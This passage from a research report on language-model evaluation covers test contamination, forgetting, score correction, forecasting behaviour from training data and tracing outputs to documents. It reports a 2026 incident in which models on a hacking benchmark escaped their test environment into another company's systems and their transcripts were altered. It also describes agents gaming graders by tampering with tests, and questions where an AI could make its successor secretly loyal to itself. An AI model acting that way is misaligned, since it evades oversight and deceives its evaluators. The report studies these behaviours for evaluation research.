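| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
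| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for all twelve effects exclude zero, but the effects are modest given that each answer appeared 64 times in the training data. A model that recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the rest scores r + (1 − r)/4, so these effects correspond to recalling between 4 and 14 percent of the answers.

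The effect sizes also depend on the settings. Singh applied the adapters at 28 to 44 percent of full strength, and full strength might well have produced larger effects. One model's SQL answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.8, which makes the output very random. Singh also used only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

### Why rewording broke one memory and not the other

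The two experiments seem to disagree about whether memorized answers survive rewording because their rewordings removed different things. In Singh's tasks, the key and the correct value stay the same in every version. Similarly, a pupil who has learned that the answer to question 17 is B can still answer correctly if the teacher rewrites the question but keeps its number. In the MATH experiment, the wording of the problem was the cue for the memorized solution, so rewording removed the cue. Changing the numbers also made the old answer wrong.

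Other differences may have contributed. Singh's models are at least 20 times larger than those in the MATH experiment, they could already read well when the exposure began, and they only had to choose among four values. Neither study varied these factors one at a time across both kinds of task.

Both results are hard to apply to a frontier model. A strong model solves many problems unaided, and it might recognise a reworded problem and recall the original answer, which the small MATH models could not do. The doses also differ. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 100 copies of MATH would make up about 0.001 percent of the data, and reaching 2 percent would take more than 200,000 copies. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the share of the data matters, in which case a few stray copies would do little. If the number of copies matters more, the threshold could be much closer to the one they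 found. Singh's result is more relevant to leaks in post-training, and Singh doesn't offer it as an estimate of the effect of accidental web contamination.

### How exposure fades

A model that is trained on a test question early may have lost any benefit by the end of training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured this with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, inserted some questions into the training data between 4 and 144 times, and left out 10,000 others.

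They first trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended in a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model. The 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52.1 percent on questions that were not in its training data, 67.6 percent on those that appeared 4 times and 95.4 percent on those that appeared 144 times. Four copies added about 15 points, whereas 10 copies of MATH had added almost nothing. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test only requires the right option to become more probable than the others, while MATH requires the model to produce a whole solution.

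The effect shrank with more training data. For a model of 124 million parameters, 12 copies added 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla amount, but nothing detectable after 15 times that amount. In another run, the team inserted all the copies early, then trained the model on new text. After a further five times the Chinchilla amount, even 144 copies made no measurable difference. The text had to be new, because forgetting stalled when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Copies spread evenly through training had more effect than copies clustered at the beginning or the end.

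The same thing happened in OLMo 7B, a larger model trained on open data. The team inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared, although about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight decay, the share of an early update that survives directly in the final weights is

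w = Π (1 − γᵢλ), multiplied over all later steps

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5 percent of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, the models forgot even faster. From other models' training settings, the team estimates that OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent. These estimates are rough, and the team had to assume Llama's weight decay.

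We can't count on a model to forget test items it saw in the last stages of training. For example, Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained copies of ZebraLogic puzzles, and the model saw too little new text afterward to make forgetting them likely.

### Training on the test task

A model can also do better on a test because it was trained on the same kind of question, even if it has seen none of the test's own items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. Developers do it when they add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. The paper treats the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

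The team tested 56 base models and compared those trained before November 2023 with later ones, using the regression

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used for pretraining, c is the point at which scores rise above chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, the arithmetic problems. The team then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 maths problems. Both advantages fell to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

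Memorized test items probably don't explain the original gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the team scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its full text. A large gap appeared when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with all the options listed, so newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests.

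Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them, but the practice material is hard to choose. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on four sets of 1,000 reasoning examples. Its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which set was used for fine-tuning.

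Their alternative is to have models practise on the test itself, using almost none of its answers. A model first trains by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer. It then attempts the other questions many times and is rewarded for whichever answer it gives most often. In published results, a group of fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter maths models beat their base model by 27 points on average, but the gap nearly vanished after all of them had practised this way. The practice didn't simply make every model equal, since models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel also found that models that had practised on half of the MATH500 questions did about as well on the other half.

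Equal practice doesn't correct for test answers that one model has memorized and another hasn't. It also requires permission to train the model, which outsiders rarely have for the best commercial systems. And it measures how well a model does after practice, which helps in judging training methods but is less useful to a hospital that will use the model as sold.

### Correcting a score of 80 percent

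Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 items, and a search of its training data finds copies of 30 percent of them. If S is the reported score, b the share of exposed items and δ the average effect on those items, the score without exposure would be

S₀ = S − bδ

The evaluator doesn't know δ. The experiments above suggest several values:

| Effect on exposed items | Source of the figure | 10% exposed | 30% exposed | 60% exposed |
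|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | OLMo 7B on two benchmarks, after further training | 79.8% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| 11 points | Singh's largest effect | 78.9% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| 17 points | OLMo 7B just after seeing four copies | 78.3% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| 43 points | 1.6-billion-parameter model, 144 copies | 75.7% | 67.1% | 54.2% |

With 30 percent of the items exposed, the corrected score could be anywhere from 67 to 79 percent. If the exposed share is also uncertain, the range is 54 to 80 percent. Sampling error on 1,000 items adds only about 2.5 points either way. Another model with a clean score of 75 percent could therefore be better or worse than this one.

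The largest effects are unlikely here, because they come from models that passed only about half of the unseen questions. A model that would pass 90 percent of the exposed items without exposure can gain at most 10 points on them. Even if the model passed all 300 exposed items, it must have passed 500 of the other 700. If the exposed items are no easier than the rest, its score without exposure would therefore be at least about 71 percent.

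The evaluator can do better by scoring the two groups separately. Suppose the model passed 270 of the 300 exposed items (90 percent) and 530 of the other 700 (75.7 percent). Dropping the exposed items would give a score of 75.7 percent, which is too low if the exposed items are easier. The evaluator can check this with models that never trained on any of the items. If they score 8 points higher on the exposed group, exposure accounts for about 6 of the 14 points, and the corrected score on all 1,000 items is 78.1 percent. Yang and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment for their rain gauges. The correction works only if the evaluator can find clean models and the difference in difficulty is similar for all of them.

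A corrected total also doesn't identify which correct answers resulted from exposure. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) points out that a corrected model can match an unexposed one in total accuracy while answering different questions correctly. Its method for multiple-choice tests trains several copies of the exposed model with the data in different orders. The paper argues that memorized answers depend more on that order than real knowledge does. If the copies' probabilities for the correct answer have a standard deviation of σ, the method multiplies a high probability by 1 − 2σ. With σ at 0.2, for example, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.54. In tests on two models with 3 billion parameters, this came closer to the unexposed model's probabilities than paraphrasing the questions did. Outsiders can't use the method on a closed model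 because they can't retrain it.

### What to publish with the score

Given such wide ranges, an evaluator should publish the original score and the assumptions behind any correction along with the corrected figure. Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields to accompany each published score:

| Field | What the evaluator states |
|---|---|
| Strata | Scores for named groups of items, with the size of each group and a confidence interval |
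| Elicitation | The software that ran the test and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how they were combined |
| Contamination controls | "Controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable" for each of the five types of contamination |
| Regeneration | Whether others can make fresh items using a published procedure |

There is no field for the exposure effect, but an evaluator could list exposed and unexposed items as two strata. The software version also matters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70 percent until the program's developers fixed the fault in August 2025.

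Evaluators can enter "unknown" on the form, because requiring certainty about closed training data would penalise honest evaluators. They should add whether nobody outside the developer could know, nobody checked, or someone knows and won't disclose it, so that readers can tell which missing information only the developer can supply.

Evaluators can still claim too much on the form. One sample record marks acquired contamination, in which the model finds the answer during the test, as controlled. The evaluator had switched off the network and read the transcripts, but nobody had monitored whether the model stayed inside its test environment, so under the form's rules the entry should be "unknown". The monitoring requirement reflects an incident in July 2026, when models taking a hacking benchmark broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems. Investigators found that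 the transcripts had been altered.

The two outside coders who looked for the five types of contamination also checked the form's other fields. They looked at one score in each of their 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. Of the 38 documents left after exclusions, 39 percent fully reported results by group, 13 percent elicitation details, 11 percent regeneration status and only 5 percent controls on direct contamination.

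These percentages are rough, because the coders often disagreed. The audit measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across the eight things they coded, κ ranged from 0 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder who later recoded five documents reached 0.84 against their own earlier answers.

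Some κ values are low because disclosure is so rare. If two coders each mark 90 percent of documents "absent" at random, they will agree on 82 percent of them by chance. That explains the κ of 0 for derivative contamination, where the audit's coders agreed on 79 percent of documents, but not the low value for results by group, where they agreed on only 45 percent. One of the paper's authors, who knew its hypotheses, settled the disagreements. Evaluators filling in the form about their own tests should find it easier than the coders did, since evaluators know what they did, but the audit didn't test this.

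Official guidance can help with the entry for acquired contamination. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards agency NIST, published a page on cheating in tests of AI agents. According to Angulo and colleagues, the page distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent finds the answer, from grader gaming, in which the agent exploits the scoring, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its work. Grader gaming calls for a better-designed scorer. The four-field form doesn't cover grader gaming, so an evaluator has to report separately whether an agent could exploit the scorer.

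## Predicting behaviour from the contents of the training data

An evaluator with access to a training corpus can use it to find copies of test items, and also to forecast some of the behaviour of a model trained on it before running any tests. These forecasts are good for the probabilities of individual words, fairly good for some kinds of knowledge, and poor for the choices a model makes after post-training.

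### Word statistics

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how well three simple statistics predict the probability that a model gives to a word. They fitted the regression

log p(w) ≈ β₀ + β₁ log f₁(w) + β₂ log f₅(w) + β₃ s(w)

Here p(w) is the model's probability for the word w, and f₁ is how common the word is in the corpus. f₅ is the probability of the word given the four words before it, estimated from counts of five-word sequences. The last term, s, is the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and the average embedding of the words before it.

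The team fitted this to about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the models' training data, using 1,418 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training). The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and spanned three architectures. At the best point in each model's training, the three statistics explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance in its log-probabilities.

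The share of variance that the forecast explains peaks early in training, when a model has learned little more than how common each word is. The share then falls, though it stays at 50 percent or more even for the largest models. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 when 98 percent of the variance is explained, and by a factor of about 8 when 50 percent is explained. In the second case, a word with a forecast probability of 5 percent could easily have a true probability of 0.6 or 40 percent. The models began to do well on benchmarks only after the peak, so the forecast works best on models that are too weak to be useful.

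Counts from a different corpus predicted the model's behaviour almost as well as counts from its own training corpus. Someone studying a closed model can therefore use a public corpus in place of the undisclosed one. The result also suggests that these statistics mostly capture regularities of English rather than features of one corpus.

Predicting words in this way falls well short of predicting answers. If a user asks whether two drugs are safe to take together, "yes" and "no" are both common words, and the right one depends on the drugs. A forecast could be accurate for nearly every word of a long reply but miss the "not" that reverses its meaning. The regression also starts from text that a person wrote, but a model carrying out a task writes the preceding text itself, so one unexpected word early on can change everything after it.

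Word counts can still help to predict which of several corpora will produce the best score on a benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, pretrained models with up to 3.36 billion parameters on four web corpora. They compared each corpus with each benchmark using the unigram cross-entropy,

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w), summed over the benchmark's words

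where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share for the corpus. If "electron" makes up one in 1,000 words of a science test, it adds 0.020 bits for a corpus where it is one word in a million, and 0.013 bits where it is one in 10,000. A lower total means that the corpus uses the benchmark's vocabulary more often.

The largest models, trained on three of the corpora, ranked in the same order by cross-entropy as by accuracy on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison. Corpora differ in many other ways, so the team also varied the vocabulary within a single corpus. They kept the 20 percent of documents that best matched seven target benchmarks and trained on the same number of tokens as before. For models with 1.34 billion parameters, average accuracy on the targets rose by about 4 percentage points for one corpus and 3 for another, with no consistent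 gain on four other benchmarks. Copied test items explained little of this improvement, since 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained after the team removed documents that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark.

The size of the gain is harder to forecast than its direction. In the first corpus, accuracy rose by about 14 points for each bit of cross-entropy removed. At that rate, accuracy in the second corpus would have risen by 5.5 points, twice the actual gain. The method also ranked the corpora incorrectly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. The main experiments covered only base models, and counted the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds after post-training.

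### Facts and concepts

To forecast what a model knows, an evaluator can count the documents that mention a fact. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia questions, counting the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count. They also removed the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a model, which then did worse on those questions, so the documents were at least part of the cause. In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues found a similar relationship for models trained on captioned images. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, n:

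accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀ n

If b is 10 points, a model that gets 30 percent of concepts right when each has 10 training examples will get 40 percent right when each has 100, and 50 percent when each has 1,000. Each gain of 10 points takes ten times as much data. Because the formula describes averages, an evaluator could expect the model to get about 400 out of 1,000 concepts right when each has 100 examples, but couldn't tell which 400.

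A model can't recall what it has never read, but forecasts based on this are uncertain because it is hard to establish that the material is absent from the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes early work in which researchers got basic French out of a language model whose training data seemed to contain none. The paper also notes that unwanted material often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that judges whole documents must either miss it or throw away good text.

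Filtering errors add up in a large corpus. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 percent of the unwanted documents, but it discarded over 8 percent of the training data, and only 44 percent of what it removed was unwanted. If those rates held in a corpus of 500 million documents, the filter would remove about 40 million, including more than 22 million harmless ones, and miss about 360,000 unwanted ones.

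### Removing a whole subject

Even an imperfect filter can have a large effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models with little knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. They started with a list of technical terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two of them, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

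The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so the team dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For a second version, they hid the options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer separately. The filtered models scored close to chance on this version and higher on multiple choice, though still below the unfiltered model. The team found no loss of ability in subjects other than biology.

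The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. According to a summary O'Brien posted online, the filtered models had improved after 10,000 steps but still performed well below the unfiltered one. The prediction that these models would lack the knowledge therefore still held after substantial further training.

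The effect of filtering disappeared when the models were given relevant text to read. In a test of 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, with the relevant abstract included in the prompt, the filtered models did well because they could still understand and use a text on a subject they had not been trained on. A corpus can therefore support a forecast of what a model will recall unaided, but many models now work with a search tool, and the forecast gives little information about what those systems can do as a whole.

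In another experiment, the team had a model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and added the rewritten versions to the training data. They reasonably expected this to lower the scores further, but fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the scores. The team suspects that even incorrect text about biology made the models more familiar with its concepts, which helped them guess.

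In the discussion below O'Brien's summary, a commenter objected that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general physics, chemistry and biology, so filtering would work only if it removed those subjects too. The experiment can't test this objection, because a base model with 6.9 billion parameters reasons poorly. The objection applies more strongly to today's best models, and an evaluator who relies on filtering should test whether the model can derive the missing facts as well as recall them.

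### Text about AI and a model's choices

Web text contains many stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on them will learn that this is how an AI behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, which differed mainly in what they had read about AI:

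- The baseline trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary data.
- The filtered model trained on the same data without most of its discussion of AI. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining data.
- A third model trained on the ordinary data plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI chooses to misbehave.
- A fourth trained on the ordinary data plus the same amount of text in which an AI faces similar temptations and behaves well.

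The team measured behaviour with 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from source texts about AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar material, the team generated the synthetic documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents.

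Before post-training, the baseline chose the misaligned action on 45 percent of the article questions. Filtering lowered this to 31 percent and the positive documents lowered it to 9 percent, while the negative documents raised it to 51 percent. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40 percent for the baseline, 22 percent with filtering, 6 percent with positive documents and 40 percent with negative ones. Unlike the harm from the negative documents, the benefit of the positive ones carried over to the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

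The article questions favour the positive documents, because each document showed an AI in a scenario like one of the questions, choosing the aligned action, and gave the reasons for rejecting the other. On an ordinary benchmark, this would count as contamination, because the training data revealed the answers. The result on the textbook questions is better evidence, although the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on related themes. In a further experiment, stories about friendly AI companions in rewritten classic novels helped much less than the targeted documents. An evaluator who only counted positive descriptions of AI in the corpus would have missed this difference.

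### What a two-option question measures

A model that picks at random scores 50 percent on these questions, so the baseline's 45 percent isn't clear evidence of bad intentions. Small models also tend to favour an option because of its position. The team asked every question in both orders, which means that a model that always chose the first option would also score 50 percent. If a model chooses by position a share g of the time, and otherwise picks the misaligned action at a rate m, its score is

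g/2 + (1 − g)m

If g is 0.8 and m is 0.25, this comes to 45 percent. A model that picked the aligned action three times out of four whenever it took account of the content would therefore look almost indifferent. So part of the fall from 45 to 9 percent could come from the model getting better at recognising which option is expected, even if what it would otherwise prefer hasn't changed.

The format also removes most of the difficulty of misbehaving, because the scenario names both actions and the model only has to pick a letter. In real use, a model would have to find the opportunity, come up with the harmful action and carry it out over many steps. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for tests of that kind and describe the results as propensities. The questions are a reasonable way to detect that a change in the training data had some effect, but the 9 percent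 does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

### How post-training changes the ranking

The team then gave all the models identical post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They also trained versions that received the negative documents only late, either in midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions, with a prompt telling the model that it is an AI:

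| Training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Negative documents at the very end only | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |

The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining behaved worse than the baseline before post-training and much better afterwards. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate of misbehaviour was 21 percent for this model and 34 percent for the baseline. It came second among the four main models, although a ranking based on their training data, or even on their behaviour before post-training, would have put it last.

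Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The table partly supports this. Post-training lowered the rate by 20 to 26 points for all three models trained on negative documents, but by only 4 for the baseline. However, the models trained on the documents late improved about as much as the one trained on them throughout, so timing doesn't explain the improvement. The late-trained models ended up worse because they started much higher. It is unclear why the model with ten times as many negative documents started lower, and the team has no explanation either. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

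The model trained on positive documents kept its advantage over the baseline, which is the best evidence in the study that pretraining text has a lasting effect. But the documents weren't necessary for a low rate of misaligned actions. With the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model without these documents, chose the misaligned action 8 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with positive documents.

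In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a trial of the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. One version was trained on 340 million tokens of the positive documents, another on the same amount of the negative ones, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. Their scores on the original questions were in the expected order, but closer together. On most tests of realistic chat, the positive and negative versions behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests of agents, such as coding tasks that could only be passed by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, which would also fit the improvement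 in the table above.

### When the earlier text still matters

Pretraining text seems to have most influence where post-training leaves a question open. *Model Spec Midtraining* describes models that had identical fine-tuning but applied different values, because earlier training documents had explained the same behaviour in different ways. Anthropic reports on its research site that combining such documents with fine-tuning reduced harmful behaviour by agents more than fine-tuning alone, at every amount of fine-tuning data tested.

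*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training can override this influence. In its invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One group of models was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on text about dispatchers who minimise cost. Both groups were then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either goal. In later tests where the fair crew was not the cheapest, a 110-billion-parameter model from the charter group followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

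The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones where the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew over the fair one. The same model now followed the charter 13 percent of the time. In conversation, its answers still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before. Someone who had read the 190 million tokens and then interviewed the model would have been confident in a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

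Rules without examples also transferred poorly. When the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses, the large model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read the charter. In a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The kind of post-training mattered too. In one model, reading the charter raised the model's use of it by 34 points after training on examples, but by only 8 after a form of reinforcement learning. Most of these results come from one training run and one rather artificial task, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

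Other work suggests that text from early in pretraining has deeper effects. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short first-person reflections, written to fit a list of values, to about a tenth of the documents. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only at the end. After identical post-training, the model that had them throughout followed the listed values more closely and made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The model that had them only at the end resisted attempts to trick it into harmful replies at least as well. The advantage of starting early shrank when the post-training responses didn't match the values in the reflections.

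This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that positive documents worked nearly as well when added in the last 1 percent of training. However, the two teams used different text and tests, and Minder and colleagues found that the best timing depended on the behaviour. An evaluator therefore needs to know both what text the model was trained on and when. Even a published corpus may not show the timing if it comes without the training order.

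The more general prediction that a model will act like the people who wrote its training data also becomes less reliable after post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every case. The average differences were small, but the gap grew across generations of the Qwen models.

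An evaluator who wants to predict conduct should therefore start with the post-training data, which is far smaller than the pretraining corpus and can overrule it with a few hundred examples. Even a full reading of both would miss influences that have no visible cause in the text. And none of these forecasts identifies the documents behind a particular output, which takes different methods. The table lists the inferences from the best supported to the least:

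| Forecast | What the evaluator looks for | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of individual words | Word and phrase counts | Strong: the same pattern in 1,418 checkpoints | Doesn't determine answers or actions |
| Poor recall of a subject | Thorough removal of the subject | Strong for one subject, in models retrained without it | Fails when the model can look things up |
| Average accuracy on a class of facts | Number of documents that mention them | Fairly strong: found for text and images, with some retraining | Can't predict a single fact |
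| Which corpus gives the best benchmark score | Overlap in vocabulary | Moderate: controlled training of small base models | Fails for grammar, arithmetic and other languages |
| Choices of a base model on set questions | Text about AI in similar situations | Moderate: large effects, but one run per condition | Questions resemble the added text |
| Choices after post-training | The same text, its timing and the post-training data | Weak: the ranking of models changed | A few conflicting examples can reverse the result |
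| Conduct in realistic tasks | Text about how AI behaves | Very weak: mixed results, with no average effect in OpenAI's trial | Depends heavily on later training |

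## Tracing a behaviour back to training documents

When a model fails a test, somebody has to work out which part of its training to fix. Suppose a hospital adapts a foundation model to summarise patients' letters, and the summaries sometimes leave out the dose of a drug. The National Academies committee warned that such a fault may come from the base model, the adaptation or an interaction between the two. That makes it hard to correct the fault and decide who is accountable for it, especially if different companies supplied the two parts.

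### Finding the stage

The evaluator can start by running the same test on checkpoints saved after each stage of training. To separate the adaptation from its interaction with the base, the evaluator can also adapt a second base model with the same data. Suppose these are the shares of summaries that omit a dose (all figures invented):

| Base model | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Change |
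|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | +16 points |
| B | 5% | 6% | +1 point |

The interaction is the difference between the two changes, 16 − 1, or 15 points. The adaptation data do little harm to model B, so nearly all of the fault comes from combining them with model A. If both rates had risen by 16 points, the evaluator would suspect the adaptation data. If model A had omitted 20 percent of doses before adaptation, the evaluator would look at its pretraining. When most of the fault comes from an interaction, the comparison can't show who is accountable, because either supplier could prevent the fault by changing its own part.

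A base model may fail because it hasn't learned to follow instructions, so the evaluator should put a few finished summaries in its prompt. Post-training can also reverse a difference between base models, as it did for the model that Tice and colleagues trained on stories about misbehaving AI. Evaluators can't tell what caused a change just from the training stage in which it occurred. Olmo 3's score on the ZebraLogic puzzles rose more in a stage where researchers found no copied puzzles than in the stage where they found many.

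Finding the training stage where a behaviour first appears can greatly narrow the search for the documents that caused it. Post-training supplied 1.7 million of OLMo 2's 3.2 billion training documents, so if a fault first appears there, testers have only about one document in 1,900 to examine. Outsiders testing a closed model usually can't compare versions from different stages, because they have only the finished model.

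### Matching the wording

The simplest way to look for the source of an answer is to search the training data for its wording, as OLMoTrace does. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used it to trace OLMo 2's answers to moral dilemmas. For 26,382 English answers, 96.4 percent of the matching documents came from pretraining, 0.8 percent from midtraining and 2.8 percent from post-training.

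The matches don't establish that the model learned its moral reasoning in pretraining, because nearly all of its training documents come from that stage. Post-training supplied only about 0.05 percent of the documents, but its share of the matches was about 50 times as large. That doesn't prove that post-training was the main source either, because later stages contain many step-by-step explanations, which may match the way an answer is written without being the source of its content. Farid and colleagues raise this possibility for languages such as Russian, where later stages supplied a larger share of the matches.

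Only about 3 percent of the tokens in the English answers matched the retrieved documents word for word, and the figure was nearly the same for correct and incorrect judgments. Farid and colleagues take this as a sign that the model draws on many sources instead of copying. That is plausible, but a close paraphrase of a single document would also have little overlap. Text matching is most useful when the faulty output is distinctive, such as a private phone number or a misspelt drug name.

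### Comparing next-word frequencies

An evaluator can also count what usually follows a given phrase in the corpus. For a context c and a next token w,

p̂(w | c) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

These frequencies would minimise the pretraining loss exactly, so they describe a model that had perfectly memorized its corpus. The usual measure of how far a real model's probabilities p differ from them is the total variation distance,

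TV = ½ Σ |p(w | c) − p̂(w | c)|

which is 0 when the two agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "Canberra" 900 times and "Sydney" 100 times. A base model that gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 has a distance of 0.02, so its occasional wrong answer reflects the corpus. If the post-trained version gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60, the distance is 0.50, and the evaluator should look for the cause in post-training.

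*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) makes this comparison for base models with up to 12 billion parameters. Because most long contexts occur only once, the contexts came from a sample balanced by length and frequency. The distance was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of these contexts. The best matches were mostly boilerplate, such as standard lines of code and page markup.

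Many other contexts matched badly. For the largest model, the worst-matched tenth of contexts occurred a median of two times in the corpus, compared with about 22,000 for the best-matched tenth. A context that occurs once has only one recorded continuation, so a mismatch there is usually due to the sparse count rather than the model. But the models also matched badly on some very common contexts. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the 12-billion-parameter model matched worst where the corpus had the widest variety of continuations.

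The method works only for contexts that occur word for word in the corpus, which rules out most new test questions. It also covers one token at a time, while a fault such as a missing dose develops over a whole summary.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model would have changed if one document had been left out of its training. They come from statistics, and in 2017 Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks. For a training document z and an output q, called the query, the influence is

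I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss. Dividing the influence by the number of training documents gives the predicted change in the loss on q if z is removed. A positive score means that the document made the output more likely, and a negative score means that it made the output less likely. An evaluator can therefore use the wrong answer as the query and look for high scores, or use the right answer and look for low ones. The formula has three parts:

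- ∇L(q), the query gradient, gives the rate at which the loss on the output would rise as each of the model's weights increased.
- ∇L(z), the training gradient, gives the same rates for the training document.
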